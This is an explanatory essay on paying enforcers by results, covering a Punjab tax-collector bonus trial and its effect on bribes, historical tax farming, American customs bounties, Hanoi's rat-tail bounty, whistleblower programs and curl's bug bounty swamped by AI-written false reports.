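Under the flexible scheme, everyone started with a supplement roughly equal to their salary, and a committee of senior officials raised or lowered it by three-quarters of base pay. The committee could use its own judgment, but it settled on a formula that weighted revenue growth at 40 percent, growth in the tax base at 25, accuracy at 15, a director's opinion at 10 and satisfaction at 10.

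Inspectors on the revenue-only scheme received an average bonus of Rs. 255,773 in the second year, slightly more than a year's base pay at about Rs. 20,000 a month. The other two schemes paid about as much, so the size of the bonuses can't explain why the schemes' results differed.

### Revenue, satisfaction and accuracy

Khan and colleagues report revenue in log points. A log point is a difference of 0.01 in the natural logarithm of revenue, which for small changes is close to 1 percent. Across the three schemes, second-year revenue was 9.4 log points above the controls, or 9.9 percent. These are the results by scheme, each compared with the control circles:

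| Second-year result | Revenue only | Revenue plus | Flexible bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue, log points | +12.9 | +9.3 | +5.6 |
| Revenue from the current year's bills, log points | +15.2 | +8.1 | +3.5 |
| Satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 1 | −0.006 | +0.029 | −0.053 |
| Inaccuracy of assessments (control average 0.339) | +0.002 | +0.028 | −0.016 |
| Government's net return on the bonuses | 35% to 51% | 14% to 28% | −14% to 0% |

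Revenue-only pay did best of the three schemes, but the differences in total revenue could easily be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for the current year's bills, where revenue-only pay beat the average of the other two schemes by a statistically significant margin.

Accounts of the trial use the figure of 46 percent in two different ways. Over two years, revenue grew by 28 percent in the control circles and by 41 percent in the bonus circles, a growth rate 46 percent higher. IGC's *Property tax experiment in Punjab, Pakistan*, a project page from one of the trial's funders, instead gives 46 percent as the total growth under revenue-only pay.

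The government did receive the extra money. Owners pay the tax at a bank, and the researchers found no significant discrepancy when they checked a sample of the teams' reports against bank receipts. They also looked at appeals in 22 circles, in case collectors had demanded money that the government would later have to return. Appeals amounted to at most 1.5 percent of annual revenue and were no more common in bonus circles. Closer monitoring wasn't the main cause of the increase, since 70 circles that got the same progress reports and meetings but no bonuses showed no significant gain.

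Staff received most of the extra revenue. In the second year, revenue-only circles brought in an additional Rs. 51 to 56 million, and the government paid Rs. 37 million of it in bonuses. Because the benchmark was low, the government also paid a commission on money the teams would have collected anyway.

### How a bonus raises the price of a bribe

An invented example shows why paying collectors more can increase bribes. A property owner owes Rs. 10,000 in tax, and the collection team can erase the bill. The government could seal the property if it found out, and the owner values that risk at Rs. 1,000, so he will pay a bribe of up to Rs. 9,000. The team values its own risk and discomfort at Rs. 2,000, so it won't accept less. If they agree on the midpoint, the bribe is Rs. 5,500.

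Now the government offers the team 30 percent of whatever it collects. Hiding the bill costs the team Rs. 3,000 in lost bonus, so the lowest bribe it will accept rises to Rs. 5,000. The owner's limit is still Rs. 9,000. The bribe rises to Rs. 7,000, and the government still collects nothing.

A neighbor with the same bill has more to lose from being caught and will pay a bribe of at most Rs. 4,000. Without the bonus, she pays Rs. 3,000. With the bonus, the team wants at least Rs. 5,000, so there is no deal and she pays the full Rs. 10,000 in tax.

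In the researchers' model, an owner and a collector collude as long as

r + α + β < 1,

where r is the bonus rate and α and β are what hiding each rupee of tax costs the owner and the collector. Raising r pushes some pairs over the limit, and they stop colluding. For the rest it raises the bribe, provided the owner has some bargaining power. Garoupa and Klerman's warning about enforcers who earn less than the full fine applies here too: a 30 percent commission leaves plenty of room for a bribe that suits both sides.

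### Who paid more tax and who paid more bribes

The researchers surveyed more than 16,000 properties. They chose about 12,000 at random and the rest from lists of properties that collectors had newly assessed or reassessed. Few owners in a pilot survey would say whether they had paid bribes, so the main survey asked how much the owner of a similar property would typically pay in bribes in a year.

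The bribe owners reported averaged Rs. 1,875 in the control circles and Rs. 594 more in the bonus circles, an increase of 32 percent. Owners in the bonus circles also described bribes as about 30 percent more frequent. The increase in frequency is statistically significant by the usual standard, but the increase in amount falls just short. The typical owner's tax bill didn't measurably change.

The extra tax came from a small group of properties. Over two years, teams on a bonus added or revalued about 83 more properties per circle than the 97 per circle in the control group. About 74 of the 83 were new to the tax rolls, equal to only 3 percent of a circle's taxable properties. Over half of the newly listed properties predated 2011, and a third were more than five years old when the trial began. The collectors had probably known about these older properties all along and listed them once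 they could earn a bonus for it.

Collectors chose valuable properties to reassess. Even in control circles, reassessed properties had a taxable value 67 percent above the typical property's, and their owners paid about Rs. 2,763 more in tax a year. In bonus circles, the gap in tax was Rs. 1,884 wider. Owners of reassessed properties did not report the increase in bribes that other owners did. One result also suggests that friends and relatives of politicians, whom collectors tended to spare in control circles, lost that protection in bonus circles, but it is one of many results the researchers tested.

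### Did one-sided pay work?

By the government's own accounts, it did. Collectors also didn't charge people more than they owed. The official value of a typical property was nearly a fifth below the surveyors' estimate, while reassessed properties were valued about correctly on average. Because most bills were too low, collectors could raise a lot of money by assessing properties accurately.

The collectors also had less power than a Medicare auditor or a police department. They told the researchers that influential taxpayers could have them transferred and that shopkeepers' associations could make trouble. This may be why a revenue bonus didn't lead to the extortion that made tax farming notorious. Collectors who have nothing to fear from the people they tax might show less restraint.

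But most owners were worse off. The researchers' survey figures imply that the average tax bill rose by about Rs. 350 a year. If the answers about bribes reflect what people paid, the average owner's bribes rose by about Rs. 520, so collectors may have taken more in extra bribes than the government took in extra tax. The comparison is rough because some respondents may have given the price of a bribe without meaning that most owners pay one.

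Revenue figures can't show this cost, and the satisfaction scores didn't show it either. The researchers could rule out a change in satisfaction of more than about 0.04 on the 0-to-1 scale. They point out that an owner might be satisfied with the tax department because a bribe lowered his bill. In the invented example, the neighbor who loses her deal is only Rs. 1,000 worse off, since she no longer pays a bribe or runs a risk that she valued at Rs. 6,000. The owner who keeps bribing is Rs. 1,500 worse off, but he still pays less than his tax bill.

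Summaries of the trial often leave out the bribes. IGC reports in its headline findings that the gains did not come at the expense of taxpayer satisfaction, and J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomized trials, opens *Property Tax Experiment in Punjab, Pakistan* with a similar statement. The researchers' own plain-language account, Microeconomic Insights' *Impact of incentives on tax collectors and taxpayers*, is more direct and describes the effect on most properties as a transfer from the taxpayer to the collector.

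In their welfare calculation, Khan and colleagues treat a bribe as neutral because the collector gains what the property owner loses. They therefore equate the scheme's benefit with the government's net revenue. A government that values its citizens' money more than its collectors' illegal income would estimate a smaller benefit. The researchers recommend combining such bonuses with closer monitoring and direct penalties for taking bribes.

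### Why the quality measures added little

Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory implies that neglected tasks should be paid for as well as the measured one, and the revenue plus scheme was an attempt to do this. It may have made owners slightly happier, but assessments became no more accurate, and if anything less so. Bribes followed much the same pattern under all three schemes.

The main reason is probably that neither added measure penalized a collector for taking a bribe. Satisfaction scores could stay high while bribes rose. Accuracy scores should have caught collusion, since a hidden tenant makes the official value wrong, but the survey covered only about 25 properties per circle. In a circle of 2,500 properties, a team that corrected 100 would on average change the result for only one sampled property, whereas the commission paid for every correction.

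The first year's accuracy score had another weakness. Because of problems with the survey, the researchers based the score on the correlation between official and surveyed values, so a team that undervalued every property by the same percentage would have scored perfectly.

The flexible scheme gave staff a weaker and less predictable reason to collect more. It paid no direct commission, and the committee announced its formula only about six months after the trial started. The resulting rankings also correlated only weakly (0.27) with those the revenue plus formula would have produced.

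The trial is good evidence that adding other measures to a revenue bonus can dilute it. It is much weaker evidence against paying for quality, because the added measures were poor at detecting the harm the bonus caused.

### Better postings instead of money

The same researchers then tested a reward that required no bonuses in *Making Moves Matter* (Khan, Khwaja and Olken, 2019). Inspectors competed in groups of about ten, and at the end of the year they chose among the group's postings in order of how much their circles had improved. Revenue rose by 4.9 log points in the first year and by 9.2 among inspectors who joined in the second, about the same as under the average cash scheme.

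The gains lasted after the competition ended, probably because owners keep paying tax on a property once it is on the tax rolls. Running the competition for two consecutive years raised revenue no more than running it once. Inspectors may have been discouraged by having to defend a posting they had just won, or may not yet have known their new circle well. The researchers suggest using such rewards only every few years. Their study does not consider bargaining over bribes, so it doesn't show whether competing for postings avoids the side effect of the cash bonus.

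### Paying for the taxpayer's verdict

In a later trial in the Kyrgyz Republic, described in *Bribes vs. Taxes*, Amodio, Choi and colleagues (2021) targeted the bribes directly. The trial covered 50 local tax offices and 356 inspectors. Bonuses depended on anonymous ratings, from 0 to 10, that small businesses gave the inspectors who visited them, and not on revenue. One version used a plain average of the ratings, and the other gave more weight to ratings from smaller firms.

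Firms reported lower bribes and fewer inspections under both versions. The drop in bribes was statistically significant only with the plain average, and the drop in inspections only with the weighted one. Tax revenue rose under both, and the increase was statistically significant with the weighted average. Lower bribes could have led more firms to bribe instead of paying tax, but fewer inspections gave them fewer chances to do so.

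Inspectors still adapted to the formula. With the plain average, they targeted firms that could pass the cost of a bribe on to their customers and so had less reason to give a bad rating. Amodio and colleagues found no such targeting when smaller firms' ratings counted for more.

The bonuses lasted only two months, and many of the firms paid a fixed license fee, which gives an inspector less to misreport than Punjab's property tax does. A rating could work badly where the inspector can please a taxpayer by lowering the bill.

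## Tax farming: the historical record

The tax collectors in the Punjab trial earned about 30 percent of the extra revenue they brought in, whereas a tax farmer kept all of it. The farmer, either a person or a company, usually won an auction for the right to collect a tax, paid the ruler a fixed sum called the lease price, and kept whatever was left after the costs of collection. Rome, France, England and the Ottoman Empire all used this contract, some of them for centuries, so historians can study how farmers behaved over long periods and when rulers changed the terms or abandoned the contract.

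The historical record doesn't show how often tax farmers demanded money that nobody owed. It contains nothing like Medicare's appeal figures, and no control group of similar provinces where salaried officials collected the same tax. Much of the testimony also comes from people who wanted to get rid of the tax farmers.

### What the highest bidder is buying

In an invented example, a province owes 100,000 coins a year in tax, and collecting them costs 10,000. A tax farmer who takes only what the law allows can pay up to 90,000 for the lease. Once he has agreed on a price, he keeps every extra coin he collects. A harsher bidder who expects to squeeze out another 30,000 by spending 5,000 on guards can pay up to 115,000.

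If only one bidder is that harsh, he wins at just over 90,000 and keeps nearly 25,000. If two are, they bid the price up to about 115,000, and the 25,000 goes to the ruler. The honest bidder loses in both cases. With two harsh bidders, the ruler profits from extortion he didn't order, and if he stops it, the next auction will bring in 25,000 less.

Johnson and Koyama (2014), in *Tax farming and the origins of state capacity in England and France*, model an auction among bidders who differ in how cheaply they can collect. The winner pays roughly what the runner-up would have paid. With many bidders, this is close to the most the winner could afford, so the ruler gets nearly all the gain. They count this as an advantage, because the auction selects the cheapest collector without the ruler having to know anyone's costs. But the ruler can't tell from a high bid whether the bidder collects cheaply,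 collects harshly, or has overestimated the harvest and will have to squeeze people to break even.

Tax farming does remove the farmer's temptation to take bribes. In the Punjab researchers' model, a commission of 100 percent leaves no room for a bribe. Johnson and Koyama quote a historian who says that English customs farmers were less likely to collude with smugglers than local officials were. This doesn't apply to the farmer's employees, who don't keep the surplus.

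### Rome's contractors and the courts

Roman tax contractors, called publicani, worked through companies. According to the magazine Archaeology, these companies competed at auctions held in Rome, and the winner collected a province's taxes for the next five years. In 123 BC the politician Gaius Gracchus introduced this system in Asia, a rich new province in what is now Turkey. As The Spectator's *Ancient and modern* explains, the state got the year's money all at once and didn't need a civil service to collect it.

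The main tax in Asia was a tithe, which *Roman Taxation and Monetary Production* describes as a percentage of the produce rather than the fixed sum that Spain and Africa paid. A percentage takes less from farmers in a bad year, but somebody has to estimate the harvest. If the contractor's agent records 120 bushels for a field that produced 100, the farmer owes 12 bushels instead of 10.

The provincial governor was supposed to prevent this. But Rome's provinces had started out as military commands, as ACOUP's *How to Roman Republic 101, Addenda* (2023) points out, so the official responsible for checking the tax companies held a post designed for fighting wars. A law of 123 BC also let the equites, the wealthy class that held the tax contracts, sit as jurors when governors stood trial for corruption. A governor therefore had less to fear from a later trial if he let the contractors do as they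 liked than if he protected the people of Asia. Equites who won tax contracts were themselves safe from prosecution for extortion, according to *The Publicani and the Governors of Asia* (2025).

Kiser and Kane (2007), in *The Perils of Privatization*, attribute the problem to the senators, who were supposed to control the contractors. People moved back and forth between the two groups, and some senators had invested in the tax farms. In the terms used for Medicare, some members of the principal (the senate) were receiving a share of the fee paid to the agent (the contractors).

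None of this gives a figure for how much the publicani overcharged. The ancient evidence is thin, and modern writers sometimes go well beyond it. *Trading of shares in the Societates Publicanorum* (Poitras and Geranio, 2016) found that the ancient sources don't support the popular claim that Romans actively traded shares in these companies.

### France: salt quotas and special courts

The French crown merged its main tax farms into a single company, the General Farm, in 1681. The company collected the salt tax, customs duties and sales taxes until the Revolution. The farms supplied up to 45 percent of the king's ordinary revenue between 1662 and 1773. Even before the merger, the right to sell salt cost 13.8 million livres a year under the lease that began in 1663, according to *Mapping the Grandes Gabelles in Early Modern France* (Davoine, Enguehard and colleagues, 2026).

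In most of northern France, people had to buy one minot of salt (about 49 kilograms) a year for every 14 people over the age of eight. In some districts, agents delivered the salt on a fixed date and households had to pay for it. By the late eighteenth century, a minot cost about 60 livres in the region and about 2 livres in Brittany, which was exempt from the tax. A household with seven people over eight therefore owed about 30 livres a year for salt that would have cost about 1 livre in Brittany.

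Estimates of the burden vary a lot. *Extractive Taxation and the French Revolution* (Giommoni, Loumeau and Tabellini, 2026) puts it at about 13 percent of an average household's income in the high-tax region, while *The Political Costs of Tax Enforcement* (Davoine, Enguehard and Kolesnikov, 2026) puts it at about 5 percent for ordinary peasants.

White (2004), in *From privatized to government‐administered tax collection*, finds that the farmers continued to earn high returns in the eighteenth century. But the price of salt is a poor guide to their profits, because they had more control over enforcement than over the price. The mapping study attributes the high prices to the farmers' lack of competition, which is hard to reconcile with its own account that the crown fixed base prices by ordinance in 1680 and later raised them mainly through surcharges.

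Where salt cost thirty times as much on one side of a border as on the other, people smuggled it for a living. Legay's *Faux-saunage* mentions Bretons who hid salt inside loaves of rye bread. The ordinance of 1680 set a penalty of nine years in the galleys for armed smugglers who worked in groups, and death for repeat offenders. Local magistrates, who distrusted the tax system, were reluctant to apply these penalties, and smugglers often appealed successfully.

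The crown responded by bypassing the magistrates. It set up special courts at Valence in 1733, Reims in 1740 and Saumur in 1742, with well-paid judges whom it could remove. A trial could be over in 24 hours, the testimony of two officers was enough to convict, and the court at Reims allowed no appeal. Agents received a bonus when a court convicted someone they had arrested. By the Revolution, these courts had tried more than 30,000 smugglers. They sentenced people to death or the galleys at least twice as often as ordinary courts did.

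The reform raised an agent's reward for accusing a doubtful suspect and nearly abolished the risk of reversal. Davoine, Enguehard and Kolesnikov note that the bonus gave officers a reason to slant their testimony. Nobody knows how many of the 30,000 were innocent. The reform also made it possible to prosecute the many agents who smuggled salt themselves, so some of the extra severity fell on the farm's own staff.

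The researchers could measure the public's reaction by comparing municipalities just inside the high-tax region with those just outside, before and after the new courts opened. Violent conflicts over salt smuggling increased twentyfold on the high-tax side. The increase was larger near the courts, and there was no increase along stretches of the border where the price gap was too small to make smuggling profitable. They estimate that a 38 percent cut in the high-tax price, which the crown never made, would have avoided these conflicts at a cost of 13 percent of its salt revenue.

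This is good evidence about harsh enforcement but weaker evidence about tax farming. The crown created the courts and set the tax, and a salaried customs service with the same powers might have provoked just as many fights. The same limitation applies to Giommoni and colleagues, who find more than twice as many riots between 1750 and 1789 in the most heavily taxed quarter of districts as in the least taxed, but compare high taxes with low taxes rather than tax farmers with officials.

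The tax farmers had the same trouble with their agents that kings had with the farmers, and their home inspections for salt fit the theory of unpaid tasks better than the riots do. The quota salt was for cooking and the table, and households that salted meat or fish had to declare it, so the company wanted its agents to inspect homes. According to a dictionary of the General Farm published by MESHS, a French research institute, agents made little money from these inspections, and the company had to remind them to inspect.

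### Longer leases in the Ottoman Empire

A tax farmer with a short lease has little reason to care what condition he leaves the taxpayers in. Suppose a village can pay 100 coins a year indefinitely. If he also seizes its plow oxen, he can collect 150 this year, but after that the village can pay only 60 a year.

| Length of lease | Total if the farmer leaves the oxen | Total if he seizes them |
|---|---|---|
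| 1 year | 100 | 150 |
| 2 years | 200 | 210 |
| 3 years | 300 | 270 |
| 10 years | 1,000 | 690 |

Ottoman leases ran for one to three years, and many ended sooner. If someone made a better offer partway through, the tax farmer had to match it or give up the lease. Of 206 contracts between 1535 and 1620, a tenth lasted less than a year (Balla and Johnson 2009, *Fiscal Crisis and Institutional Change in the Ottoman Empire and France*). Four partnerships held the salt works at Salonica in 1618 alone.

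In 1695 the sultan began converting these leases into life leases. In theory this should prevent stripping, because a tax farmer who expects to hold a village for decades has a reason to leave it its oxen. Balla and Johnson say the motive was the treasury's need for money. The two aims are compatible, since people will pay more for a lifetime of revenue than for a year of it.

The remedy depended on farmers believing that the lease would last. In 1714 the sultan took back the life leases in most provinces, and in 1717 he reinstated them at prices nearly 50 percent higher. If a life lease has an even chance of being canceled each year, it lasts two years on average, which in the example above is short enough to make seizing the oxen worthwhile again. Some farmers broke the terms in turn by passing their leases on to their children instead of giving them back to the state, and some stopped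 sending money to Istanbul.

Many leaseholders also didn't collect the tax themselves. One or two thousand people held life leases at any time in the eighteenth century, and another five to ten thousand worked as their subcontractors and financiers. The subcontractors were often people who had held the old short leases. They now had longer terms, but a leaseholder's lifetime interest in a village protects it only if the person who collects the tax there also has a long-term interest.

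Even a secure life lease does not discourage ordinary overcharging. A tax farmer who takes 110 coins a year where the law allows 100, and does the village no lasting damage, gains 10 coins a year for life. A longer lease discourages only harm that would later reduce the farmer's own income.

In 1793, after failing to get a foreign loan, Selim III revoked the life leases and went back to short ones. *Ottoman State Finances in European Perspective* finds that central revenue was only marginally higher in the 1780s than in the 1560s. It is much harder to tell whether villages did better under life leases, because lease records show what tax farmers paid the sultan, not what they collected from taxpayers. Historians usually treat lease prices as the result of open bidding, but lobbies connected to the Janissaries, the sultan's elite infantry, sometimes shut rivals out of the auctions.

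### Why rulers put up with it

Economic historians argue convincingly that capable rulers kept farming their taxes because the realistic alternative was usually worse. Kiser (1994), in *Markets and Hierarchies in Early Modern Tax Systems*, treats the choice as a principal-agent problem. A king couldn't tell whether a customs officer in a distant port was lazy or taking bribes, but a tax farmer at least had his own money at stake. White explains France's long reliance on tax farming in similar terms, and adds that the crown found it hard to borrow cheaply anywhere else.

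White also finds that the farmers absorbed the risk of fluctuating revenue. Johnson and Koyama accept that risk mattered but doubt that it explains much. English and French kings gave farmers rebates in wartime and after other shocks, so the "fixed" payment often varied. It is also not obvious that a king feared risk more than a merchant did, or that his fear changed in the years when England reorganized its farms.

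They think credit mattered more. Between 1614 and 1656, French farmers' advances to the king ranged from about 50 to 130 percent of the lease price. But a king who owed money to a farmer could cancel the lease and sell it to someone else. French kings often did this, breaking the leases on 26 of the 68 largest farms between 1598 and 1655.

Dealing with a single syndicate could bring a king less revenue than an open auction, but it made lending to him safer. Suppose a syndicate can raise 80 a year from a tax, and the king's own officials could raise only 60. In Johnson and Koyama's model, the two sides split the extra 20 equally, so the king gets 70 and the syndicate keeps 10. An open auction might have brought him nearly 100. But if he cheats the syndicate, he has to rely on his own officials and loses 10 a year, which gives him a reason to repay.

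The drawback was that the ruler came to depend on the agent. In October 1783 the French finance minister, d'Ormesson, canceled the General Farm's lease. Holders of 30 million livres of the company's notes demanded their money, the farmers warned the king that his credit would suffer, and within days he dismissed the minister and restored the lease. The king had also been a shareholder. The arrangement ended only with the Revolution. The new National Assembly abolished the salt tax in March 1790, the company ended soon after, and the revolutionaries executed 28 of the farmers in 1794.

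Tax farming also gave rulers less reason to develop the ability to collect taxes themselves. A ruler can learn roughly what a tax is worth from an auction, so under open bidding he gains less from standardizing weights, rules and records. Altay (2023), in *A Theoretical Assessment of Commitment Problems in Tax-Farming Contracts*, makes a related point about the Ottomans, who developed auctions while Western European states built up monitoring.

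England abandoned tax farming early. Elizabeth I had farmed the customs from the late 1560s, and historians agree that she made more from some of her farms than she ever had from direct collection. In 1604 the crown leased the main customs to one syndicate, which became its banker. The syndicate's rent rose from £112,400 a year to £172,500 by 1638. The crown deliberately didn't push for more because it accepted a low rent in return for loans.

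By the 1660s the customs had become simpler to run, partly because of work done under the farmers. If the king's officials in the example can raise 76 instead of 60, he loses only 2 a year by ending the syndicate's contract, which pays him 78. Charles II canceled the customs contract in 1671 and put salaried commissioners in charge. The excise, a tax on goods sold within the country, followed in 1683.

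*Optimal Rent Extraction in Pre-Industrial England and France* (2005) credits the change with moving the farmers' profits to the government and dramatically improving its finances. Some of the improvement must have had other causes, since Parliament also took control of spending and founded the Bank of England within a dozen years.

The usual explanations for dropping the tax farmers in 1671 are a quarrel between the Lord Treasurer and the head of the new syndicate, the cost of war with the Dutch, and the king's extravagance. Protecting taxpayers doesn't seem to have been the aim. Danby, who ran the Treasury from 1673, would have liked the farmers back because he didn't know where else to borrow.

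## Bounties: customs officers, whistleblowers and bug hunters

American customs officers still kept part of what they seized two centuries after Charles II put salaried commissioners in charge of England's customs. They earned bounties, which are payments for each violation or fault someone finds, whereas tax farmers bought the right to collect a tax. Governments and companies have since offered bounties for rat tails, evidence of fraud and flaws in software, and some of these schemes have lasted much longer than others.

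### Customs officers on a share

From 1789, Congress offered customs officers a share of fines and seizures, known as a moiety, but they made little use of it in the early decades. Early officers "administered the law in a mild and indulgent manner" and merchants mostly paid willingly, according to a passage from the legal historian Nicholas Parrillo's *Against the Profit Motive* (2013) quoted by the Cato Institute. After Republicans raised tariffs in the 1860s, officers had more evasion to find and a stronger reason to look for it. Under *An Act to regulate the Disposition of the Proceeds of Fines* (1867), the government kept half the proceeds, the informer got a quarter, and the port's senior officers split the rest.

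The penalties could far exceed the unpaid duty, because an importer could lose the value of the goods over one false entry. In 1873 the metal importer Phelps, Dodge & Company paid about $271,000 to settle a case over its invoices. By its own account, the firm had underpaid duty by less than $2,000. The officers' share depended on the settlement, so they gained nothing by keeping the penalty in proportion to the unpaid duty.

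Congress tried a similar arrangement for other taxes in 1872, when it let the Treasury hire outsiders to recover money that people had withheld. As a safeguard, the statute quoted in *Sanborn v. United States* required a contractor to first state under oath who owed the money, what the claim was and which laws the debtor had broken. John Sanborn began that July with a sworn proposal about evaded liquor taxes. His later contracts covered hundreds of railroad companies, nearly every one in the country, and he had no particular evidence against most of them.

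Sanborn collected about $427,000 and kept half. A House committee concluded in 1874 that the government's own revenue officers would have collected most of it anyway. Punjab's bonus scheme also paid a commission on money that would have come in without it, but Sanborn's rate was higher and he had no benchmark to beat. The oath did not screen his claims because nobody at the Treasury checked whether he knew what he swore to.

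The scandal helped end both arrangements. Congress repealed the contract law and, in June 1874, abolished the customs moieties. It still let the Treasury reward people who seized smuggled goods. In those cases, the evidence was usually the goods themselves.

States and counties continued to hire "tax ferrets", who earned a commission on any property they found that owners had left off their tax returns. They looked mostly for intangible assets such as bonds and loans, which an assessor couldn't see from the street. Some were officials and others were private contractors, whose job resembled that of a Medicare recovery auditor.

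### Why legislatures turned to salaries

*The Banishment of the Profit Motive from American Government* (Parrillo, 2014) distinguishes bounties from fees for services that people wanted. Clerks who earned a fee for each immigrant they naturalized had a reason to approve applicants, and they granted citizenship faster and more willingly than the salaried examiners who replaced them. Prosecutors who earned a bounty for each conviction had a reason to act against people. Both kinds of pay rewarded only one outcome, so fees led to mistakes in people's favor and bounties led to mistakes against them.

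It made sense for lawmakers to offer bounties for enforcing unpopular laws. Until the mid-nineteenth century, unpaid or barely paid residents did much of the law enforcement in American towns. This worked when most people supported the law, but it worked badly for high tariffs, new excise taxes and bans on alcohol, because few people would antagonize their neighbors without being paid for it.

According to Parrillo, bounties produced a lot of enforcement, but they didn't reduce resistance to unpopular laws and quite possibly increased it. A government can't catch most evaders, so it relies on people who comply without being chased. People comply more willingly if they believe officials have no personal stake in enforcement. Legislatures eventually put enforcers on salaries to win back that trust.

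An invented example shows how much this could matter. People owe $100 million in tax and pay $90 million voluntarily. Bounty hunters recover 30 percent of the missing $10 million and keep half, which leaves the government with $91.5 million. If resentment then cuts voluntary payments by 3 percent, the government ends up with $89.2 million, less than the $90 million it collected before hiring the hunters. But the hunters' recoveries rise from $3 million to $3.8 million because there is more evasion to find, so the scheme would seem to be improving to anyone who judged it by recoveries.

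Parrillo's evidence for this comes from what lawmakers said and did, and from modern research in psychology and sociology. Nobody measured voluntary compliance before and after the change, so the size of the effect is unknown. The hospitals Shi studied are a partial counterexample, since they stopped making doubtful admissions when auditors paid on commission reviewed more of their bills. But hospitals depend on Medicare for income and have staff to study its rules. The argument seems strongest for large numbers of ordinary people whom the government can rarely check.

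### A bounty on rat tails

Customs officers had to find a merchant to accuse before they could collect a bounty. A bounty can fail more directly if people can manufacture what it pays for.

In 1902 French officials in Hanoi feared that rats would bring plague from China by ship and train. In the colonial archives, the historian Michael Vann found a file on their response, with more than 100 sheets recording how many rats were killed each day that spring and summer. According to *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (2018), the daily count began at 500 and at one point passed 20,000.

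The city offered the public a bounty for dead rats. Officials didn't want thousands of carcasses at city hall, so they asked for only the tails and paid about a penny for each. After about three months, they found live rats without tails outside the city. They then found people in suburban villages farming rats for the bounty, and a black market that brought rats in from across northern Vietnam.

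The officials wanted to reduce plague by reducing the number of rats in the city, but the number of tails handed in was only loosely related to either. Somebody who cut off a tail and released the rat earned the same penny as somebody who killed it, and the released rat could still breed. Garoupa and Klerman warn that a generous reward can lead enforcers to pay for offenses. Rat farming was a simple case of this, since it was profitable whenever raising a rat cost less than a penny.

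Vann interprets the rat farms as Vietnamese resistance to colonial rule. People who felt no loyalty to the government had little reason to respect the purpose of its bounty, but the money alone would be enough to explain the farms. His account doesn't establish how many tails came from farmed rats or whether Hanoi ended up with more rats than before.

In a better-known version of this story, the British in Delhi paid for dead cobras, people bred cobras for the reward, and the breeders released them when the payments stopped. *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze* (Le Breton, 2024) traces the name "cobra effect" to a 2001 book by the German economist Horst Siebert and finds little evidence that the events happened. *Cobra skin and rat tails* (The Week, 2019) also calls the story apocryphal. Hanoi's bounty is the better example to cite because records of it survive.

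### Whistleblowers

Whistleblower programs pay outsiders for information but leave most of the decisions to the government. The oldest American program rests on the False Claims Act of 1863, which Congress passed to fight fraud by Civil War suppliers. The act lets a private person sue a company for cheating the government and keep part of the money recovered.

The False Claims Act nearly failed for the same reason as Sanborn's contracts. By the 1940s, people were copying the government's own criminal indictments into civil suits and claiming a share of the recovery. In 1943 Congress barred suits based on information the government already had and cut the rewards, after which few people sued. Congress strengthened the incentives again in 1986. Parrillo counts the resulting suits, first against defense contractors and then against health care companies, as a return of profit-seeking enforcement.

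A whistleblower files the suit in secret and gives the evidence to the Justice Department, which has at least 60 days to investigate before the defendant has to respond. The department can take over the case, leave the whistleblower to pursue it alone, or ask the court to dismiss it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency, keep more control because their whistleblowers submit tips and can't bring the case themselves.

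| Program | Whistleblower's share | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act | 15–25% if the government takes over the case, 25–30% if it doesn't | A settlement or judgment that brings in money |
| SEC | 10–30% | Penalties above $1 million, and collection of the money |
| IRS (main program) | 15–30% | More than $2 million in dispute, collection of the tax, and an end to the taxpayer's appeals |

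The Supreme Court confirmed in *Polansky* (2023) that the government can have a False Claims Act suit dismissed over the whistleblower's objection, even years after declining to take it over. A doctor had alleged that a consulting company helped hospitals bill outpatient care as inpatient stays, the same kind of bill that Medicare's auditors had pursued. The government decided that the burden of the litigation outweighed the likely recovery. A whistleblower paid a percentage of the recovery has no reason to consider that burden, because other people bear much of it.

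Penalties for bad claims are narrow. A court can make a whistleblower who sued alone pay the defendant's legal costs if the suit was clearly frivolous or meant to harass. The SEC can permanently bar someone who files three frivolous applications for an award, and SEC and IRS claimants must sign their submissions under penalty of perjury. Someone who sends an honest but weak tip loses only the effort they put into it.

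People therefore send a lot of tips. The SEC received nearly 25,000 in fiscal 2024, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and paid about $255 million to 47 whistleblowers. Most of those awards were for tips from earlier years, so 47 in 25,000 is only a rough estimate of the odds of receiving an award. The IRS paid whistleblowers about $123 million that year, roughly 26 percent of what it had collected with their help. Whistleblowers filed 979 False Claims Act suits in the same year.

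A recovery auditor's mistaken finding can take money from someone, while a useless tip to the SEC only wastes some staff time. Customs officers differed from the SEC's whistleblowers in much the same way, because they could threaten a merchant themselves.

### What AI did to curl's bounty

Software companies and projects often pay strangers to report security flaws. They reward only valid reports, but someone who sends an invalid one loses little more than the time spent writing it. This worked reasonably well when writing a plausible report required some skill.

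The best public record of what happened next comes from curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet and runs in most phones, cars and televisions. The curl project began paying for vulnerability reports in 2019. By July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities, or about $1,100 each, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) by its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg.

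By then only about 5 percent of that year's reports were genuine. About 20 percent were what Stenberg called AI slop, reports that used confident technical language to describe flaws that didn't exist. Most of the invalid reports were therefore not obviously AI-written, though the team suspected AI in many of them.

Each report took three or four people at least half an hour, and sometimes up to three hours. At a 5 percent success rate, the team spent at least 30 person-hours to find one real vulnerability. Some of its seven members had only three hours a week for curl. For the sender, a report with a 1 percent chance of earning $1,100 was worth $11 on average, and a chatbot could write it in minutes.

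Stenberg tried several less drastic remedies before ending the rewards. LWN, a news site about free software, reports that he made senders declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The reputation scores on HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, didn't deter newcomers, since they had no reputation to lose.

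The bounty ended on January 31, 2026, and curl moved its reports from HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub. Two weeks later, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* noted that fewer reports were arriving but that some were still slop. He wasn't sure whether the end of the bounty or the change of platform explained the drop. The team found GitHub unsuitable and, according to *curl security moves again* (2026), returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards.

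In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg reported that submissions were arriving at about double the 2025 rate and that 15 to 16 percent were genuine vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the slop began. Nearly all of the senders had used AI. These figures imply that curl was receiving, without paying for any of them, about six times as many genuine reports as in early 2025.

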